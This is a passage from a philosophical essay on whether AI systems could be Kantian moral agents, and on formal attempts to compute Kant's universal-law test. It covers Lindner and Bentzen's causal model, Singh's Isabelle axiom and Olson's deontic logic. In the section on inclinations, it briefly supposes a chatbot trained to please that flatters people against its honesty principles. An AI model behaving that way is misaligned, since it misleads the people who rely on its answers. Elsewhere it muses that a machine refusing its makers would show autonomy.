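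Benossi and Bernecker can accept this. They follow Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek's reading, on which autonomy means making the moral law binding on oneself, not inventing it. But on this reading it should not matter who first supplied the law, and Benossi and Bernecker say little else to show that a robot could not make it binding on itself. They would need to explain what that involves. To tell whether a child has done it, we look at whether she stays honest when her parents ask her to lie for them. A machine might pass the same test by refusing its makers, although they could have programmed the refusal too.

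### Freedom to choose

Kant distinguished animal choice, which impulses determine, from human choice, which impulses only influence. Manna and Nath group machines with animals, because a machine cannot go beyond its program and so can never act otherwise. Dieter Schönecker, in his chapter of the collection, adds that a quantum computer would not be free either, because chance is not freedom in Kant's sense.

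One reply is that responsibility may not require the ability to do otherwise. Benossi and Bernecker borrow an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and has a device that will make Jones decide to do it if he seems about to decide against it. Jones decides to kill Smith on his own, so the device never operates. Many philosophers hold Jones responsible, although he could not have avoided the killing. Benossi and Bernecker conclude that robots could be responsible even if they are not free. This goes too far, because we blame Jones for a decision he made himself, and whether a machine ever makes up its own mind is the question at issue.

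Another reply uses Kant's two standpoints. In 1996, Coleman proposed that a computer's hardware corresponds to Kant's sensible world and its software to the intelligible one, as Richard reports in *Coleman's Kantian Computers*. A physicist can explain a computer's output by voltages, and a programmer can explain it by the program's logic. If a person's actions can both have physical causes and follow reasons, perhaps a computer's can too. Coleman also proposed a program, called Prational, that would implement Kant's moral theory, and she concluded that a computer could be a person. Richard thinks the comparison is flawed. He also objects that Coleman doesn't detail what Prational would contain, and that her programs face the problem of whether they would ever stop.

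The comparison shows that an explanation by reasons need not compete with an explanation by causes. But Kant placed the intelligible world outside time, whereas someone wrote the software at a particular time and it runs step by step. Just before mentioning the turnspit, Kant said that it makes no difference whether matter drives the mechanism or, as in Leibniz's theory of the soul, ideas do, and he would have said the same of software.

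A defender of machine moral agency can make better use of a passage that Schönecker quotes from the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where Kant says that we can't observe a thinking being from outside and can represent others as thinking beings only by transferring our own consciousness to them. If so, we have never observed freedom in other people. We credit them with it because they seem to be like us, even though their brains obey the same physical laws as a computer. Obeying those laws therefore can't exclude the computer, and the question becomes whether it is like us in the right respects.

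### Inclinations for duty to oppose

A computer may differ from a person in that nothing tempts it. Manna and Nath stress that, for Kant, "ought" applies only to beings who could act against reason. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) go further in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, holding that a moral agent has to struggle between inclination and the moral law, and choose the law. A machine that is never hungry, frightened or vain has no inclinations to struggle against.

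Powers saw it as a strength that his machine would not suffer from weakness of will or need regret, because it would always act as its moral categories required. He concluded that the ability to reason morally might not depend on a free will. Chakraborty and Bhuyan reply that Kant never separated the two. They are right about Kant, but their demand for a struggle is too strong. Kant thought struggle was a feature of morality in beings like us, but he also described a holy will, such as God's, which has no inclinations contrary to the law. Such a will is perfectly good, even though "ought" does not apply to it.

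A holy will always does what is right because its own reason determines it to. Powers's machine has no inclinations to tempt it, but that is not evidence of a holy will, since a stone has none either.

A machine may also have something that resembles an inclination. Benossi and Bernecker mention self-driving cars, in which an instruction to protect human life may conflict with a lower-level rule about comfort. A chatbot whose training rewarded it for pleasing people may tend to flatter them when its written principles call for honesty. But Kant defined inclination as a dependence of desire on feelings, which always indicates a need. The car does not need its passengers to be comfortable, and unless it has feelings, it has two conflicting rules but no temptation to follow the wrong one.

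### Moral feeling

Schönecker makes feelings the centre of his case. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For beings who can be tempted, the moral law is a command, and they have to recognise that it binds them.
2. No proof can show them this. They recognise it directly, through a feeling of respect for the law.
3. Feelings have a quality that one can know only by having them.
4. Computers have no feelings.
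5. So computers cannot recognise that the moral law binds them, and they have no practical reason.

The second step relies on the role Kant gave to feeling in morality. Schönecker points out that, for Kant, we know what to do through reason but become aware that we *must* do it through the feeling of respect. Kant later described four moral feelings: pleasure or displeasure at whether one's acts agree with the law, conscience, love of other people, and respect for oneself. He held that nobody can have a duty to acquire these feelings, because a person entirely without them could not feel bound by any duty.

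For the third and fourth steps, Schönecker uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves it and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. So a complete physical account leaves out the quality of experience. Schönecker adds that we can know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, but that there is nothing it is like to be one.

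Jackson's example of Mary works against Schönecker here. If Jackson is right, a complete physical account of Mary's brain would leave out what red looks like to her, even though she sees it. A complete account of a computer could likewise leave out feelings even if the computer had them, so Schönecker needs some other reason for his fourth step. He ends by comparing computers that feel to planets that fly, which illustrates his view but does not support it.

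He also argues that respect comes from reason, which is not part of nature, so a computer would lack this feeling even if it had other feelings. But human brains are part of nature too, and Kant did not take this to show that people lack respect for the law. This reply is not evidence that any computer feels respect. A chatbot may say that it does, but it could have learned the words from people who felt it.

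Schönecker allows that a machine could probably run some version of the universal-law test, since the test does not require feelings. The machine could then act in conformity with duty, but it would not understand what a duty is.

### Understanding

Stahl has a different reason for thinking that a computer would not understand what it was doing. He defines information as data with meaning, and argues that computers process only the data. If I push an old lady off the pavement into the road, I may be saving her from a reckless skater, doing as she asked, or trying to get a lorry to run her over. Perhaps a bird startled me, or I had taken drugs. This is the problem of relevance again. Stahl argues that people can solve it because they are in the situation and understand what it means.

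Stahl used the Moral Turing Test, which Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed in 2000. An interrogator discusses morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Stahl thought a computer was unlikely to pass any time soon, because it would have to understand language, and he thought this required taking part in the life in which people use it. He suggested that a machine might need a body, emotions and an upbringing.

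Language models have since learned to discuss cases like the old lady's without any of these. Stahl's pessimism is hard to reconcile with the high ratings that GPT-4o's advice received in Dillion and colleagues' survey, although the survey was not a Moral Turing Test. He had conceded that his argument applied to the computers of his day and did not prove that computers could never understand. He also said that passing the test would not settle a machine's moral status. A critic can therefore still deny that the models understand, but can no longer support the denial by citing an inability to discuss such cases.

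Kant supplies a more general argument. To apply a rule, someone has to judge that the case falls under it. If this took a second rule, applying the second rule would take a third, and so on without end. So at some point we have to judge without a rule, and Kant called the ability to do this a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. Computers have only rules to work with, so they would seem to lack this talent. Schönecker sets out this argument but declines to defend it, because people's quick judgements may follow rules they are unaware of. Churchland's face-recognising network is another reason to doubt the argument, since it runs on rules of arithmetic but has no rules about faces.

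Schönecker is similarly cautious about Kant's claim that a thinker must be able to attach "I think" to all their thoughts. Even if computers have no self, he says, they might combine information under a control unit, and we might fairly call this thinking. He bases his argument on feeling because he is not confident that these other arguments exclude machines.

### A history that others engineered

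Engineers can answer most of these objections by promising to add the missing capacity to a later model. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, therefore assume a robot that has consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on its values and revise them. They argue that it might still not be responsible for its actions, because of how it came to have these capacities.

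One argument for this view relies on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought hard about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he hires brainwashers to replace her values with Ann's without her knowledge. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and endorses her new life whenever she reflects on it. The two women are now alike in every relevant way, but Mele says that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

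Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in Beth's position. It may learn a great deal for itself, but only after somebody gives it a goal. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a program tries to maximise a numerical reward, and engineers choose what earns the reward. The robot did not choose this goal and cannot get rid of it. Any goals it later acquires develop from the one that others gave it.

Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the reply that genes and upbringing do the same to us. They answer that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to a normal upbringing. But the dean overrode values that Beth already had, whereas a new robot has none to override. Mele's account does cover such cases, since he says that a devil could create an agent whose values were compelled from the start. But as they acknowledge, Mele does not require that anyone do the compelling.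 If blind causes can compel, evolution has compelled us. A baby does not choose to want food, comfort and its parents' attention, and few adults can stop wanting such things.

People may differ from programmed machines in being able to give up many of the values they start with. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who grows up with his father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later gives it all up to work for peace. They doubt we can even imagine this story about a robot. But if autonomy depends on being able to change one's values, a robot that could revise its own as deeply as the mercenary did would be as autonomous as he is, whoever built it.

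Kant would have found the appeal to a machine's history strange. He noticed the same problem about God, whose act of creation might seem to determine everything his creatures do. Kant admitted that nobody can conceive how God could create free beings. But he did not conclude that we are unfree, because he thought that causes in time do not determine a free being considered from the intelligible standpoint. A Kantian who accepts this about God's creatures needs a reason other than a machine's history to deny that it can be a moral agent.

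### Tonkens's argument against making one

Suppose that engineers could overcome all these objections. In 2009, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that Kant's ethics would then forbid them to go ahead. The argument, which White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, sets out in order to answer it, has this shape:

1. A Kantian machine would be rational and free.
2. Whatever is rational and free is an end in itself, so nobody may treat it merely as a means.
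3. People would make the machine to serve human purposes, and so would treat it merely as a means.
4. So making the machine breaks the ethic that its makers give it.

Anyone who accepts one of the earlier objections will say that no machine could be rational and free in Kant's sense. If so, the machine cannot be wronged, but its makers have produced a tool rather than a Kantian agent. Tonkens's example is a military robot that cannot hold its fire when it receives sound orders to shoot. White grants the first premise for the sake of a machine that really is free, and accepts that such a machine could sometimes act immorally.

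The second premise is Kant's own, and White supports it with Versenyi's remark that it is irrelevant whether a moral agent has a human body or a mechanical one. Tonkens seems reluctant to accept its consequence. He thinks we should by default deny machines the rights and standing of human beings, and that anyone who disagrees must give a reason. But Kant has already given a reason to grant them to any machine that is rational and free.

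The weak point is the third premise. White replies that makers who act in good conscience, and who let the machine exist as an end in itself, do not violate the formula of humanity. This seems right, because the formula forbids treating someone *merely* as a means. A farming couple may have a child partly because they need help on the farm, and still love her, educate her and let her leave. Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that parents bring a person into the world without her consent. He concluded that they owe it to the child to make her content with her condition, as far as they can, not that having her was wrong.

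So the wrong is avoidable, though White gives little reason to expect that people would avoid it. A company that had spent heavily on a machine would probably not let it leave. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2024) makes a narrower claim, that it would be wrong to create artificial persons *only* to serve our ends. White's reply does not affect this claim, which may be enough to support Tonkens's argument about machines that people build to sell.

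Tonkens also accused the makers of hypocrisy, since they would be holding a machine to an ethic that forbade them to build it. He thought a Kantian machine would work out that its creation was wrong and come to see its own existence as morally abhorrent. Both arguments assume that making the machine is wrong, so they fail if its makers treat it properly. Even if its makers don't, the arguments are doubtful. If a liar teaches his son to be honest, the son should still be honest. A child whose father tricked her mother into marriage need not find her own existence abhorrent, since the trick was her father's doing. White quotes Kant's view that someone who has acted in agreement with his conscience has done all that anyone can demand of him, and a machine could apply this view to itself.

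White also tries to show that we have a duty to create Kantian machines if we can. He takes the argument from Versenyi, who held that failing to create them would neglect one of our natural gifts, and that nobody can will such neglect as a universal law. But Kant's duty to develop our talents is imperfect, so someone who could build a moral machine but becomes a cellist instead has not violated that duty.

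### Whether anyone should want a machine that can do wrong

White's free machine could misbehave, and buyers are unlikely to want that. Anthony Beavers turns this into an argument against Kant in *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* The moral law can appear as an "ought" only to a being that can break it, so engineers would have to make a robot capable of immoral behaviour for it to be a genuine moral agent. We cannot morally want that, so we should want robots that only simulate moral behaviour. Beavers then asks why we should want anything different for human beings. He suspects that Kant, who claimed to derive morality from reason alone, took the assumption that humans are fallen from Christianity.

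The first half of this argument is persuasive, since nobody would pay extra for a surgical robot that was free to harm its patients. White reports that Versenyi thought the problem could not be solved, because a perfectly safe robot would need almost infinite knowledge of what is good or bad for people in every conceivable situation. Versenyi thought the only way to make robots safe for us was to make them morally the same as us, but people are not perfectly safe either.

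The second half is weaker, because Kant wanted human beings to come as close as they can to a holy will, which never does wrong. He can agree with Beavers that the ability to do wrong has no value in itself. But he valued being governed by one's own reason. If somebody secretly gave a dishonest man a drug that stopped him from lying, other people would be safer, but the man would be no more honest. We may well be satisfied with the equivalent of the drug in a robot, since there may be nobody there whose reason it overrides. Beavers would have to show that this difference between robots and people does not matter before he could use robots against Kant.

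### Keeping machines from becoming persons

If a machine could become a moral person, its makers might prefer to prevent it, though Benossi and Bernecker describe reasons on both sides. Robots with moral agency could be more useful, for example as nurses for patients with highly infectious diseases, and in some settings it may be irresponsible to use robots without it. But persons have rights, so we could no longer give these robots all the work that is too dull, dirty or dangerous for us.

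Benossi and Bernecker defend keeping robots below this threshold. Kant did not discuss the question, so they begin with children. We may not stunt a child's moral development, because this would fail to respect her rational nature, even though she cannot yet fully use it. They argue that robots have no comparable claim, even on Kantian views that extend moral concern beyond fully rational adults. Allen Wood argues that we should respect whatever has part of rational nature, or the conditions for it, and he includes animals because they have preferences and act on them. Korsgaard argues that animals matter because things can be good or bad *for* them. Benossi and Bernecker reply that nothing is good or bad for a robot, and that if one showed signs of pain or desire, this would only be the result of our programming. They conclude that we can will a world in which everyone prevents robots from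 becoming persons, and that preventing this shows no disrespect for humanity.

This argument faces a problem whether or not a robot could have pain, desires or practical reason. If it cannot have them, there is nothing to prevent. If it could, Benossi and Bernecker need a reason to discount them, and the fact that we programmed them is a poor one, since a dog's pain still counts even though selective breeding has shaped its desires.

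A simpler but narrower defence of prevention compares engineers to a couple who decide not to have children. The couple wrong no child, because no child exists to be wronged, and engineers who never build a machine that could become a person likewise wrong no one. This defence does not settle what engineers may do to a machine that is already partway to becoming a person, which is the case most like stunting a child. Benossi and Bernecker also limit what makers may do with machines that are not persons. They hold, for example, that using autonomous robots to kill enemy soldiers violates the dignity of the people killed.

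### An experiment on someone who does not yet exist

In 1986, LaChat compared the attempt to build an artificial person with medical research. Since the Nazi doctors' trials at Nuremberg, research codes have put the subject's safety ahead of the benefits to society. They are strictest about non-therapeutic experiments, which are not meant to help the subject. LaChat thought the attempt to build an artificial person was non-therapeutic, because there would be no patient to treat until it had succeeded. The only benefit to the subject would be conscious life itself, and that life might be like that of Frankenstein's monster, who cursed his maker for making him. LaChat compared the monster's complaint to a lawsuit for wrongful birth.

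The obvious reply is that every birth is an experiment on someone who did not yet exist and could not agree to it. LaChat saw two differences. Human beings have learned from long experience how to protect a child before birth, whereas the makers of an artificial person would have almost no idea what might go wrong. And our species needs children to survive, while artificial persons are a luxury. The second difference is weak, since hardly any couple has a child to save the species, and we do not blame them for that. The first is a good reason for caution, but it would become weaker as makers gained experience, which they could do only by running the early experiments that LaChat objected to.

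He concluded that the experiment was "prima facie immoral", so it might still be permissible if its makers could guarantee the conditions of a sound birth. He looked for these conditions in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, asking whether the right to freedom of movement meant the machine must have legs, and whether the right to marry and found a family meant it may reproduce. He compared designing a person for a single task to engineering a baby without arms so that it would become a great footballer. He also asked whether engineers could give a machine the capacity for pain without causing it pain in the process.

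LaChat admitted that some of this was rather silly. But his demand for a sound birth is close to what Kant asked of parents, and it doesn't depend on consent, which neither a child nor a machine could give in advance. The demand assumes, however, that the makers know they are making a person. LaChat was not confident that they would, because he thought consciousness might emerge unexpectedly once a system was sophisticated enough, and by then it would be too late to decide whether to build it.

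## Whether the universal-law test can be computed

Schönecker did not think a computer could understand duty, but he accepted that it could probably run some version of the universal-law test. Powers proposed a machine that would do this but left some details open. A few people have written out those details, one of them three decades before Powers's proposal. Their systems are the best evidence on whether a machine could run the test correctly.

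In 1976, Moshe Kroy translated parts of Kant's first two formulas into deontic logic. He used the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's idea that we ought to do whatever we do in every morally ideal world. As Singh reconstructs it, the core of Kroy's universal-law test is that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. Olson thinks this is little more than the Golden Rule that we should not do to others what we don't want done to ourselves.

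Kroy's rule stops the borrower in Kant's example from making an exception for himself. But a machine could satisfy it by letting everybody make false promises, or by forbidding everybody to tie their shoelaces. The rule extends a verdict about one person to everyone else, but the first verdict has to come from somewhere else. It also applies to acts, so it can't distinguish two people who do the same thing for different purposes.

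### Ends and means in a causal model

Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen chose the formula of humanity instead. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, they have a programmer describe each situation by listing

- the possible actions, and the goals of each;
- any background conditions;
- the consequences, each with an equation for when it comes about;
- the people involved, including the agent;
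- which actions and consequences affect each person, and whether for better or worse.

In their simplest example, the light goes on if the agent presses the switch and the bulb isn't broken, and she can read if the light is on. One thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects her for the better and none affects her for the worse. The test is then

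action *a* is permissible ⇔ for every person *p*, Means(*p*) → End(*p*),

so whoever the action treats as a means, it must also treat as an end. For "means", Lindner and Bentzen offer a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow one, an action treats someone as a means if something that affects her, either the action itself or one of its results, helps to cause a goal. On the broad one, it is enough that the action directly affects her, whether or not this serves a goal.

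The choice matters when a runaway tram is about to kill five people and the agent can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The one person's death does nothing to save the five, who would be just as safe if he survived. Diverting the tram is therefore permissible on the narrow reading, but impermissible on the broad reading because it affects him and he gains nothing from the goal. An earlier version of the paper notes this difference and leaves the modeller to pick a reading. But people disagree about whether the agent may divert the tram, so the modeller has to settle that moral question before running the program.

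The verdict also depends heavily on the list of goals. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Nobody is worse off, but the gift is impermissible because Alice's happiness is not among Bob's goals. If the programmer adds her happiness to the list, the same gift with the same effects becomes permissible. This makes some sense for Bob, since the two cases differ in what he cares about, but in a robot the difference may be one more word in a file.

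Lindner and Bentzen accept that their principle is demanding. It requires a taxi passenger to include the driver's earnings among his goals, and someone fighting off a murderer to include keeping the murderer out of jail among hers. The second demand is absurd. Kant asked whether the other person could agree to how we treat her, but the model has no way to represent agreement.

The same gap affects the false promise. In the model, Bob has one action, "borrow", and its one consequence is that he keeps Alice's $100 forever. The programmer records both as bad for Alice, and the action comes out impermissible. But the model doesn't represent the lie, so a model of theft would be identical apart from the name of the action. In another of their models, Bob amputates his own leg to survive, which is permissible because he benefits from the goal. If a surgeon cut off Bob's leg against his will to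 save his life, the entries for Bob and the verdict would be the same.

Leaving a woman to drown is permissible too, since it doesn't use her as a means. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a principle that the agent must choose, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. This requires the agent to rescue her, but it removes the latitude that Kant allowed in helping others. An agent who could always find two people to help could never spend an evening helping just one. Lindner and Bentzen admit that they can't handle Kant's example of the man who neglects his talents, because a lazy life and an artist's life both benefit him.

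The program can still always reach a verdict, because each model has a finite number of true-or-false variables and no causal loops, so the consequences can be worked out one level at a time. Lindner and Bentzen released it as a Python package. Olson objects that the verdicts rest on an informal and subjective notion of what "affects" a person. This seems fair, since someone has to list who gains and who loses before the program runs, and that is harder than the computation.

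### Singh's system and its tests

Lavanya Singh formalised the universal-law test itself, on the practical-contradiction reading, in a Harvard bachelor's thesis. The shorter paper won KI 2022's *Best Paper Award*, a prize at Germany's national conference on artificial intelligence. Her maxims have three parts: circumstances *C*, an act *A* and a goal *G*. For example, "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money." She then defines three terms:

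- A person **wills** a maxim if, whenever *C* holds, she does *A*.
- A maxim is **effective** for her if *G* comes about exactly when she wills the maxim.
- A maxim is **not universalisable** if it is not effective in any world where everyone wills it.

Singh started from a deontic logic in which obligations depend on context and added one axiom, which prohibits any well-formed maxim that is not universalisable. This took about 100 lines of code in Isabelle, the proof checker that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used for Gewirth's argument. Isabelle can also search for proofs, and a companion program searches for counterexamples. Singh used the companion program to show that her axiom is consistent with the original logic but does not follow from it.

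She reports that the system prohibits lies but permits jokes. Both involve saying something false, but a liar's goal requires somebody to believe it and a joker's does not. If everyone lied about a matter, nobody would believe what anyone said about it, so the liar's goal would fail.

Her other case is a murderer who comes to the door asking for his victim. Korsgaard had argued that the murderer must hide his intentions, so lying to him is lying to a liar. He assumes you don't know who he is, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. Korsgaard thought that you should refuse to answer if he announced his intentions. The system classifies the lie as permissible.

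Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, and ran them on the bare logic, on Kroy's version and on her own.

| Test | Bare logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds something to the bare logic | no | yes | yes |
| Gives everyone the same obligations | no | yes | yes |
| Never yields contradictory obligations | no | no | yes |
| Treats a duty to do A and B as a duty to do each | no | no | yes |
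| Prohibits acts that not everyone could do at once | no | no | yes |
| Judges maxims and not bare acts | no | no | yes |
| Can prohibit acts that rely on a convention, such as promising falsely | no | no | yes |
| Can prohibit natural acts, such as killing | no | no | yes |

A perfect score is less impressive than it seems, because Singh chose the tests and checked her system against them as she built it. The bare logic fails the first test by definition. Singh proves that any system that passes the fourth test also passes the third. None of the tests checks whether the system permits any harmless actions.

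That omission matters, because the axiom has a slip in it. Singh found that it led to contradictions for maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". She therefore limited it to well-formed maxims, whose circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. Her condition for a person *s* is that, in every possible world,

¬(*C* → *G*) ∧ ¬(*C* → *A*(*s*)).

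In this logic, "if *C* then *G*" is false only where *C* is true and *G* is false. The condition therefore requires that, in *every* possible world, the circumstances hold, the goal fails and the person does not do the act. She then does not will the maxim in any world, so there is no world in which everyone wills it. Trivially, the maxim is not effective in any such world, and the axiom prohibits it. As printed, the axiom prohibits every maxim that meets the condition, however harmless. It does not apply to an everyday maxim such as "When I am hungry, I will eat breakfast in order to feel full", which fails the condition because people are not hungry in every possible world.

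The printed proofs support this. The proof that lying is wrong never uses the assumption that the maxim is a lie or the assumption about trust. The proof that a joke is permissible presumably works because its assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Singh notes that the proof in the murderer's case does not use the common-sense assumptions, so Korsgaard's reasons play no part in it.

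The error is easy to fix by requiring only that the circumstances *can* hold without the act or the goal. The argument against lying would still hold, because it can be worked out on paper without the faulty condition. But the permissions would be lost, because Singh's axiom specifies when a maxim is prohibited but not when it is permissible. A repaired program could fail to find a prohibition of jokes, but that would not prove that joking is permissible.

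### The false promise, line by line

Olson's logic is more explicit about how the contradiction arises. In his example, Karli considers promising falsely to repay her friend Jan, in order to have money to travel. Her maxim has an act and a purpose but no circumstances:

For( Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli) ).

To turn it into a universal law, the procedure replaces Karli with "everyone" and Jan with "someone":

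∀*a* ( Wills(*a*, HasTravelMoney(*a*)) → ∃*b* Does(*a*, falsePromise(*b*)) ).

So everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Karli also needs three facts about her world:

- **B1.** Somebody else wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** A promise to repay gets a person travel money only if the lender believes it.
- **B3.** Lenders believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

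The proof's remaining premises are rules about rational willing. Rational agents who will something also will what follows from it, and they do not will the opposite of what they will. When they act on a maxim, they believe the act is a cause of the maxim's purpose.

1. Karli wills the universal law.
2. By B1, somebody else wants travel money, so under that law there is a false promise.
3. By B3, no lender believes a promise to repay.
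4. By B2, promising to repay gets nobody any travel money. Karli therefore wills that her false promise to Jan should not get her the money.
5. Karli also wills her own maxim, so she wills that her false promise *should* get her the money.
6. She cannot rationally will both, so acting on the maxim is impermissible.

No line contains a moral opinion, which is an achievement. The weak point is B3, which implies that a single false promise anywhere would stop every lender from believing anyone. Karli's maxim already includes her own false promise. By B3 nobody would believe it, and by B2 it would not get her the money, so she contradicts herself before anyone universalises her maxim, and steps 1 and 2 are unnecessary. Kant's test was never supposed to depend on one lie ending the practice of promising.

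B3 also rules out honest borrowing. Suppose we add the fact that someone has made a false promise to repay. It follows that lenders believe no one, so no one can get a loan by promising to repay it. A woman who borrows her fare and intends to repay it then wills a contradiction too, so her borrowing is forbidden under the logic.

Olson recognises that promising survives occasional lies, and plans to add terms such as "most" and "few" to the logic. If lenders believe promises as long as most borrowers keep them, the honest woman may borrow, and the universal law can affect the result. But B1 is then too weak, because one more liar makes little difference. The programmer would have to add that people who want travel money make up a large share of borrowers. If they are only a small share, lenders will keep lending and Karli's lie will pass the test.

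### Murder, and never helping anyone

In the next example, Karli plans to murder a rival candidate in order to be hired over her and hold the job securely. The background facts are that murder achieves this only if nobody murders the murderer, and that somebody else wants to be hired over Karli. If everyone murders their rivals, somebody murders Karli, so her method fails. Her plan fails because of the universal law, since her own crime would not have brought about her death.

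But the proof depends on the word "securely". If Karli wanted only to be hired over her rival, the fact that somebody murders her would no longer be enough for the proof, because the murder might happen after she got the job. Olson could reply that nobody wants a job for one afternoon. That is true of most people, but a machine might have a goal it has to achieve only once.

The last proof is about the maxim of never helping anyone, in order to have time for leisure. It takes as background facts that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can live without some help from others, if only as an infant. If everyone who wants leisure helps nobody, nobody helps Karli, so she is not alive. But she must be alive to will anything, so in willing the maxim and its law she wills both that she is alive and that she is not. The contradiction is with a condition for willing anything, not with the maxim's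 purpose. Olson uses this difference to separate imperfect duties from perfect ones automatically, which Singh's system does not do.

Olson then derives a strange duty to help. In his logic, an act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Karli may not refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure, so she must help somebody *for the sake of leisure*. Kant would have her help because others need it, and helping usually takes up leisure time.

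The problem gets worse if the programmer adds the fact that helping people does not cause leisure. Anyone who acts on a maxim must take the act to cause the purpose, so "I will help someone in order to have leisure" becomes impermissible, even though Karli is still obligated to act on it. Most deontic logics rule this out with an axiom that whatever is obligatory is permissible, but Olson's does not include one. Its definition of "obligatory" changes the act to its opposite and keeps the same purpose. A better definition would need a way to work out what the purpose of the required act should be.

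### Why permission is harder to prove than prohibition

On Olson's definition, a maxim is impermissible if willing it together with its universal law leads to a contradiction, and permissible otherwise. A computer can confirm that a maxim is impermissible by checking all possible proofs in order of length, which will eventually uncover a contradiction if there is one. If there is none, the search goes on forever.

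There may be no program that can always tell in advance whether the search will succeed, because Olson's logic contains all the rules of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no general method can decide, for every set of first-order sentences, whether a contradiction follows from it. Some maxims may therefore be permissible although no program can confirm it.

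Olson's examples fit this pattern. His three theorems are all prohibitions, and the duty to help follows from one of them by definition. The one permission he discusses is for a surgeon to cut into a willing patient to save her life. He says this would produce no contradiction, but gives no proof.

A machine would have to stop searching at some point. If it then acts, it may act on a wrong maxim because the proof of a contradiction was too long to finish. Olson instead treats whatever the logic cannot prove permissible as impermissible. This is safer for a robot with a knife, but not for one deciding whether to pull a child out of a pond. With a time limit, the rule might forbid both rescuing the child and standing by, even though the robot has to do one or the other.

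This is less serious than it sounds, because a program can also show that no contradiction follows by finding a small imaginary world in which all the sentences are true together. Singh showed that her axiom was consistent this way. Running this search alongside a search for contradictions will settle every first-order case except those whose sentences can be true together only in an infinite world. Few everyday maxims are likely to be exceptions. The method can't yet be used for the whole logic, which includes willing and causing, because Olson hasn't defined what counts as a world for it.

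Designers can also avoid the problem by restricting the logic. Lindner and Bentzen's program always finishes because its models are finite. In a world with a fixed list of people, "everyone lies" means that the first person lies, the second person lies, and so on to the last. The limit that Church and Turing found therefore rules out a perfect, fully general test, but a machine could work without one.

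### Choosing the maxim

All of these systems begin with a maxim that somebody has already written, and its wording can decide the verdict. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everyone adopts this maxim, only the few people called John Doe will lie. Everyone else will be as trustworthy as before, so the lie will still work. Philosophers call this the tailoring problem, because the agent words the maxim to pass the test.

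To reject John Doe's excuse because his name is morally irrelevant, a program needs a definition of moral relevance. Singh has none and calls this a limitation of her system. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims altogether, which removes John Doe's excuse but also discards circumstances that matter. For example, a surgeon may cut into a patient because the patient is willing. Without circumstances, the surgeon's maxim is just to cut into a person in order to save her life, which is equally effective when she has refused. The programmer could define the act as "cutting into a willing patient", but the same method would let John Doe define his act as "lying while called John Doe" and so restore his excuse.

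The description of an act can also be tailored by leaving things out. Olson points out that a murderer could truthfully describe her act as destroying a collection of cells. Her maxim may well pass under that description, since people destroy cells whenever they chop a carrot.

A liar can also pass the test by naming an unusual purpose. Karli could say that she wants the money for a week of birdwatching in the Faroe Islands. Very few borrowers want that, so if all of them lied, lenders would hardly notice. She would fail under Olson's B3, where one liar is enough to end all trust, but so would honest borrowers. Under the realistic version, both she and the honest borrowers pass.

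For Kant, a maxim is the principle a person really acts on, so a man who invents a clause about his name to excuse a lie is not acting on that clause. We could ask him whether he would still lie if he changed his name. This works reasonably well as long as there is a fact about what he would do. Someone could test a machine in a similar way, by changing one detail of the case and seeing whether its plan changes. If it would tell the same lie under any name, the name does not belong in the maxim. The test would remove details that make no difference to the plan, but it would not remove the day of the week from the maxim of a machine programmed to lie only on Tuesdays, because that machine really would be acting on it.

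The method also provides no rule for choosing which of the details that do influence a plan belong in the maxim. Singh imagines a military drone whose maxim is to bomb a factory beside a hospital so that the war ends sooner. If its software had written "I will bomb a weapons factory", the test would not have covered the patients. She also mentions critics who say that Kant's test forbids a man to marry a man, because the human race would die out if every man did. Kantians answer that his maxim is to marry the person he loves, which everyone can adopt. One has to understand why people marry to see that this is the better description.

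The philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill argued that finding the right description probably takes moral judgement, and Olson concedes that his logic may reduce the need for such judgement without removing it. Kant may not have minded this limitation. Ramsauer, in *Kant's Derivation of Imperatives of Duty*, points to Kant's reply to an early critic, G. A. Tittel, as a sign that Kant had remarkably little interest in showing that the categorical imperative works as a decision procedure. If so, the tailoring problem counts against attempts to program the test more than against Kant himself.

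### Letting a language model write the input

Singh suggested that machine learning might one day translate situations into maxims. Researchers now call the general task autoformalisation, which *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) defines as automatically generating formal statements that capture the meaning of ordinary sentences. Writing in a formal language is no longer much of an obstacle. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), for example, describes AI agents that work directly in Isabelle, editing files, looking up known facts and checking a proof's progress.

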